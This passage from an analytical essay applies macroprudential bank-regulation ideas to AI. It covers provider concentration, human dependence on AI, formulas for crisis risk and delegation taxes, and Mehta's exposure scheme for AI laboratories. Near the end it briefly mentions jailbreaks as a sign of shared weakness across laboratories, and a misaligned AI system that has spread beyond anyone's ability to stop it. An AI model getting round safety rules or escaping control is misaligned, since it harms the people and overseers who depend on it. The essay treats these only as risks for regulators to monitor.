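The ECB collects data every year from the large banks it supervises. Machado said that more than 85 per cent of them use AI, and that generative AI often comes from a few major providers. The foreword to the ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* listed "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" among the factors that add to operational risk. The same issue contains a longer study, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026).

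EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that an ECB study calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. The study also found that institutions can share a risk even if they use the same technology for different tasks, which is a good reason to calculate concentration across the whole economy as well as for each use. A model with 20 per cent of the market for credit scoring and 20 per cent for fraud detection may look minor in both, yet a bank that uses it for both would lose two functions at once if the model failed. A bank that uses no AI could also lose money if the companies it lends to all depend on one provider.

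Writing for the International Monetary Fund in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Tobias Adrian (2026) called for a map of AI dependencies across the whole financial system, minimum resilience standards for key providers, and plans for outages that hit many firms together. Adrian, who also co-wrote the paper on ΔCoVaR, warned regulators against rules that favour a few approved providers. Such rules, though meant to make each model safer, could make the system more fragile by concentrating dependence. If firms may use only three approved models, the Herfindahl index can't be lower than one-third, however many other models exist.

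### Why attention falls on this dimension

Financial reform after 2008 also favoured the cross-sectional dimension. *All Economic Ideas are Equal, but Some are more Equal than Others*, by Ibrocevic and Thiemann, compares the reforms with Borio's 2003 proposal. Regulators had mostly adopted measures that make the system more resilient, such as extra capital for the largest banks and central clearing of derivatives, which reduces the direct links between firms. They had done little to restrain booms. Even the countercyclical buffer aims mainly to help banks survive a bust. The paper also cites Edge and Liang's survey of 54 countries, which found countercyclical policies in 18 and arrangements that favour using them in only two, France and the United Kingdom.

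Their explanation is that regulators need academic support to defend an intervention, and academics had little interest in the financial cycle. They collected 3,716 publications on systemic risk or macroprudential regulation from 1988 to 2017 and analysed the text of those they could download. Academics working without central bankers or other officials wrote 46 per cent of the publications on systemic risk alone, but only 24 per cent of those on macroprudential regulation alone. The financial cycle was largely missing from the academic work.

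This shows that the reforms and the academic literature had the same emphasis, but not that one caused the other. Economists may have studied links between banks because the data were better, or because regulators were already working on them. Ibrocevic and Thiemann acknowledge that the rules for banks that are too big to fail came more from politicians' fear of another bailout than from economic argument. These rules were among the most important cross-sectional reforms, so academic support can't fully explain the emphasis. Lobbying by banks and officials' reluctance to be blamed for ending a boom probably mattered too.

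For AI, regulators' existing legal tools are probably a bigger reason. Authorities told the FSB that they had made more progress on third-party dependence than on other AI risks, and the FSB credits this partly to existing frameworks. Financial regulators have supervised outsourcing for years, so they can add an AI company to a list of suppliers and ask for its contingency plan. Unlike a gradual loss of skill, an outage also has a date and a company to hold responsible.

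The main categories in the FSB's list of vulnerabilities are dependence on third parties, correlated markets, cyber risk, and the quality and governance of models. None of them covers the loss of people's ability to work without AI. The closest indicator records how far firms have automated their decisions, which measures delegation rather than dependence.

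## Can the two dimensions be kept apart for AI?

Economists who accept Borio's two dimensions still disagree about how far a regulator can treat them separately. This matters for AI because a rule that reduces risk in one dimension could increase it in the other.

### The dispute in finance

Borio thought in 2010 that it was dangerous to expect one measure to serve both dimensions. But in *Latent Fragility*, Bochmann, Hiebert and colleagues (2023) see a danger in studying the dimensions separately. Some economists study credit booms and others study links between banks, with little contact between the two groups, so both can miss how much more harm the same links do when a boom ends.

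Suppose the chance that several large banks fail together is 0.1 per cent in an ordinary year and 5 per cent in a year when a credit boom collapses. If a boom collapses in one year out of ten, the average chance is about 0.6 per cent, which is too high for an ordinary year and too low for a year when a boom collapses.

Bochmann and colleagues separate the two figures. They estimate the chance that a group of large banks all default within a year, and then how that chance varies with the financial cycle, meaning the common movement of bank credit and of house, share and bond prices. Their main measure has the same form as ΔCoVaR:

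ΔCoJPoD = (chance of joint default if the cycle turns out very badly) − (chance of joint default if the cycle follows its median forecast)

"Very badly" here means the worst 1 per cent of forecasts. If that is the collapse in the example, ΔCoJPoD is 4.9 percentage points.

They tested the measure on 24 banks in the euro area, the United States and Britain, using nearly 30 years of data. As with the scores for the credit gaps, 0.5 is no better than chance.

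| Period | Joint default alone | Financial cycle alone | ΔCoJPoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–12 quarters before a crisis | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 1–4 quarters before | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Quarter when the crisis begins | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| During the crisis | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The combined measure does best when a crisis begins, but the sample contains only three such quarters. Joint default alone would also score 0.62 in those quarters if a regulator treated low values as the warning sign, so the result is weak evidence for combining the two.

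The rows for the years before a crisis support Borio's view. The financial cycle alone gives the best warning one to three years ahead. The score of 0.07 means that banks nearly always looked less likely to fail together in the year before a crisis than in quiet times, which is his paradox of financial instability. In a policy brief on the same work, Bochmann and colleagues suggest using their measure to decide when to release the countercyclical buffer. That seems right, but regulators would still need a separate measure for when to build it.

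European officials may blur the line for a more practical reason. The ECB (2025) proposed merging the countercyclical buffer with the systemic risk buffer, because banks could draw on both in a crisis. An article from Eurofi (2025), a European think tank on financial regulation, suggests phasing out the systemic risk buffer. Sorting protections by whether people can draw on them and then rebuild them would make sense for AI too. Users can draw on spare computing capacity in an outage and release it the next day, but a profession that has lost its skills may need years to recover them.

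### A formula that multiplies the two risks

Meng ties the dimensions together in one formula. The chance of a crisis depends on the Herfindahl index of the AI market (M) and on leverage (L), the ratio of cognitive debt to unaided ability:

chance of a crisis = 1 − exp(−c × M × L<sup>g</sup>)

The constants c and g set how fast the chance rises from 0 towards 1. For illustration, let c be 1 and g be 2.

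| Leverage | Chance if M = 0.2 | Chance if M = 0.4 | Effect of doubling M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 1 | 18% | 33% | 15 points |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 25 points |
| 3 | 83% | 97% | 14 points |

If this formula were right, regulators who worked separately would underestimate the danger. Suppose M rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while leverage rises from 0.5 to 1. The chance of a crisis rises 28 percentage points, from 5 to 33 per cent. A competition authority that considered only the change in M would find a rise of 5 points, and an official who considered only leverage would find 13. Both would miss the other 10 points, which come from the combination.

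But Meng assumes this interaction rather than deriving it from data. The formula multiplies M by leverage, so concentration has to matter more when leverage is higher, at least at first. If the formula added the two effects, doubling M would add the same amount of harm at every level of leverage. Nobody has a record of AI crises that could be used to test which version is more accurate.

The interaction also turns negative once c × M × L<sup>g</sup> exceeds 1. Each further rise in leverage then weakens the effect of concentration, because a crisis is already so likely that little can add to its probability. With M at 0.4, this happens at a leverage of about 1.6. Meng requires elsewhere that the interaction never be negative, so the formula violates a condition of the model.

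A bigger problem is that when M is close to zero, the formula implies a crisis is almost impossible, even in a country where nobody can work without AI, as long as people use enough small suppliers. That can't be right if different companies' models make the same mistakes.

### A tax that rises with both

Meng also works out how much a government should tax delegation to make people take account of the harm it does to others. The tax has three parts:

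- Delegation raises leverage, and with it the chance of a crisis for everyone.
- People who lose skill can no longer catch errors that would have hurt others.
- Workers who produce more with AI raise the standard that their colleagues have to meet, which pushes the colleagues to delegate too.

The first part is where the two dimensions meet. Leaving out a discount for time, it is:

extra chance of a crisis per unit of leverage × extra leverage per unit of delegation × damage in a crisis

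Suppose a crisis costs €10 billion and each further percentage point of delegation raises leverage by 0.01. With the same constants as before, this part of the tax on that percentage point would be:

| Leverage | M = 0.2 | M = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €19m | €36m |
| 1 | €33m | €54m |

The charge almost triples when both double. Meng concludes that the tax should rise in calm periods, as leverage builds up, much like the countercyclical buffer.

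But at a leverage of 3 and an M of 0.4, the charge falls to €7 million, because a crisis is already 97 per cent likely and a little more delegation hardly changes the odds. A regulator who kept to the formula would therefore charge little for delegation just when dependence was worst. A limit on leverage would avoid this, because it would stay in force however likely a crisis became.

Collecting the tax would be awkward too. Meng suggests using the share of AI use as a stand-in for leverage. The hospital that uses AI as a second opinion on 60,000 scans would pay about 67 times as much as the one that uses it for 900, even though the second has no radiologists at night. Meng's model also leaves untaxed any use of AI that improves what people can do alone, such as tutoring, but a tax office can't easily tell whether someone used AI to learn or to do the work for them. Two of Meng's other suggestions,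 professional exams without AI and stress tests of work that relies on it, look more practical because they test dependence directly.

### When a backup leaves people less prepared

A regulator worried about concentration would tell every hospital to keep a second AI supplier, but this could increase dependence, because staff who never lose the AI get less practice working without it and have less reason to doubt it. In the model by Park and colleagues, periodic failures help keep people skilled.

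Suppose a hospital reads ten scans an hour, day and night, and its AI is down for 1 per cent of the year. Suppose also that adding an independent, equally reliable backup reduces the staff's practice so much that their withdrawal loss rises from 5 to 20 points.

| | One supplier | Two suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours without AI in an ordinary year | 88 | 0.9 |
| Extra errors per 100 scans read without AI | 5 | 20 |
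| Extra errors in an ordinary year | 44 | 2 |
| Extra errors if no AI is available for four weeks | 336 | 1,344 |

In an ordinary year the backup prevents 42 errors. But if a legal ban or a failure at a shared data centre removed both suppliers for four weeks, the hospital would make about 1,000 more errors than if it had never had a backup. The backup would do more harm than good if this happened more than about once every 24 years.

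This result depends heavily on how much skill the outages preserve. Ten radiologists sharing 88 hours of outages a year would each get about nine hours of practice, which is probably too little to maintain their skills. If so, the withdrawal loss would be similar with or without a backup, and the conflict would mostly disappear. Outages are also a bad way to train people, because patients suffer from the mistakes. The hospital could instead keep both suppliers and have radiologists read some scans before seeing the AI's answer. They would get regular practice, and the AI could still catch what they missed.

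Some remedies for concentration could reduce dependence. In Meng's model, people delegate less when the AI is worse, so they should delegate less if a regulator spreads them across several models that are slightly worse than the best one. Adding a backup makes the service more reliable, which leads people to delegate more.

A trial could measure how serious the conflict is. Researchers would give a second AI supplier to a randomly chosen half of a group of hospitals. After a year, they would compare how much staff in each half delegate to AI and how well they read scans without it. As with the repeated test, about 250 radiologists in each half should be enough to detect a two-point difference, though the trial would need more if colleagues at the same hospital tend to score alike. If the hospitals with a backup did no worse, regulators could safely require backups alone. Otherwise, they should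 also require practice without AI.

Real outages could test the interaction that Meng assumes. Suppose an outage causes 10 extra errors per 1,000 cases in fields where dependence and concentration are both low, 20 where only concentration is high and 30 where only dependence is high. If the effects add up, fields where both are high should have 40. A figure well above 40 would support multiplying them, at least for the size of the losses.

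### Mehta's scheme for AI laboratories

The most detailed attempt to carry both dimensions over to AI comes from Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. Pranav Mehta, of MATS Research in Berkeley, wrote it for the systems that leading AI laboratories use internally, and sees an extension to released products as a natural second phase. His measure of exposure is:

exposure = training compute × autonomy × reach

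Training compute is the number of calculations used to train the model. Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the autonomy of the most autonomous system seen so far or the reach of the most widely deployed model. Mehta's example is an internal research agent with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations of compute, autonomy of 0.70 and reach of 0.15, which gives an exposure of 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>. But the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the regulator uses the top of the plausible range for autonomy and reach, 0.85 and 0.25. The exposure rises to 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above the threshold of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the strictest tier. This is a clever feature, because a laboratory that withholds information can be placed in a stricter tier.

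In the time dimension, a Capability Surge Index replaces the credit gap. It tracks how fast the leading laboratories' total exposure is growing, their results on tests for dangerous capabilities, and how quickly benchmark scores are improving. Like the credit gap, the index is public, and a regulator must respond to it but isn't bound by it. Controls tighten when progress surges and relax when it slows.

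In the cross-section, the regulator looks for signs that risks are correlated across laboratories. One sign would be the same type of jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safety rules) working on two laboratories' models within a short period. Another would be several laboratories crossing the same danger threshold at about the same time.

The index would measure society's dependence poorly, even if it were extended to released products. The occupation in the earlier example, whose withdrawal loss more than tripled in five years, might have used the same model throughout, and that model might always have been the most widely deployed. The model's compute, autonomy and test results would then have stayed the same. Its reach would have stayed at 1 even if the number of users had grown tenfold, because Mehta measures reach against the most widely deployed model. If other laboratories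 had also made no progress, the index would have been zero for five years, and the regulator would have relaxed controls while people became less able to work without the model.

The credit gap is better in this respect. It compares the level of debt with a trend, so it stays positive for a while after borrowing stops growing. The surge index measures only growth, so it drops to zero as soon as growth stops.

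Measuring autonomy against the current leader also distorts the laboratories' combined score. Suppose two laboratories have equal compute and reach, with autonomy of 1 and 0.7, giving a combined score of 1.7. If the first then builds a system that is twice as autonomous, its own score stays at 1, the second's falls to 0.35 and the total drops by 21 per cent to 1.35. The main part of the index would fall during a surge in autonomy, much as SRISK can fall in a credit boom. The benchmarks might still reveal the surge, but a fixed scale would be safer.

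Correlation signals are more useful for measuring dependence, because a jailbreak that works on two companies' models suggests a shared weakness. But they need to be compared with what chance alone would produce. If five laboratories with nothing in common each cross a threshold in a random quarter over two years, the chance that at least two do so in the same quarter is about 80 per cent.

### What banking has and AI lacks

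Mehta accepts that the analogy with bank regulation fails in four ways. Bank accounts have to balance, so an auditor can check them, but no accounting identity exists for AI capability. No market continuously reprices the risk that a laboratory poses. AI capability can surge within weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years, so supervisors have less time to think. A central bank can act as lender of last resort when buffers fail, but nobody could do anything comparable about a misaligned AI system that had spread.

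The first two problems apply just as much to dependence. Speed is probably less of a problem, because skills fade over months or years and a yearly test could keep up with most of them. The lack of a lender of last resort may be the worst of the four. No government can train radiologists in an afternoon, the way a central bank can create money. It could keep spare computing power and a copy of an open-weight model, which would help in an outage but not if the model was wrong.

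Mehta also considers the harsher criticism that his scheme might import "the appearance of rigour" and give false assurance. He replies that he borrows the function of bank rules, not their form, and that pilot exercises would calibrate his measures or prove them wrong. The reply would be stronger if the exercises tested the measures, but they would record how quickly people sort reports, how long a breach lasts and whether laboratories adopt the fixes. A pilot could succeed on all three counts even if models with high exposure scores did no more harm than models with low ones.

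Nagaraj and Lee have a more basic objection to buffers for AI agents, which is that the harm they do has no counterpart to bank capital. They give three reasons:

- A bank's losses are all in money. Nobody has a defensible exchange rate between a leaked customer record, a mistaken payment and a breach of the rules.
- A euro of capital covers a euro of loss wherever it occurs. The protections around an AI agent aren't interchangeable, so a firm can't use spare hours of human review to reverse a transaction.
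- Money can make good a financial loss later, but nothing can take back leaked data.

They conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm, for example by removing an agent's ability to take the dangerous action. Their proof assumes that human review can't intercept such an action. That assumption is reasonable for checks made after the action, but not when a doctor has to approve a treatment before it starts.

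Meng proposes a counterpart to capital, a "cognitive reserve requirement" that sets a minimum ratio of unaided ability to cognitive debt. Nagaraj and Lee's second reason counts against this proposal, because a bank can use its capital to cover a loss in any department, but a hospital can't use its accountants' skills to read scans. Meng admits that treating ability as a single quantity is a simplification.

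A reserve could still work within one service, where skills and needs have a common unit. A region whose radiologists can read 20,000 of its 60,000 urgent scans without AI has a reserve of one-third. The size of the reserve should depend on whether people can repair the harm later. A benefits office that loses its AI for a week can pay the arrears afterwards, so it needs only a small reserve. A stroke patient can't wait, so the hospital needs a radiologist on duty who still reads scans unaided. That radiologist protects against both risks, because the skill has been kept up and doesn't depend on the model that other hospitals share.
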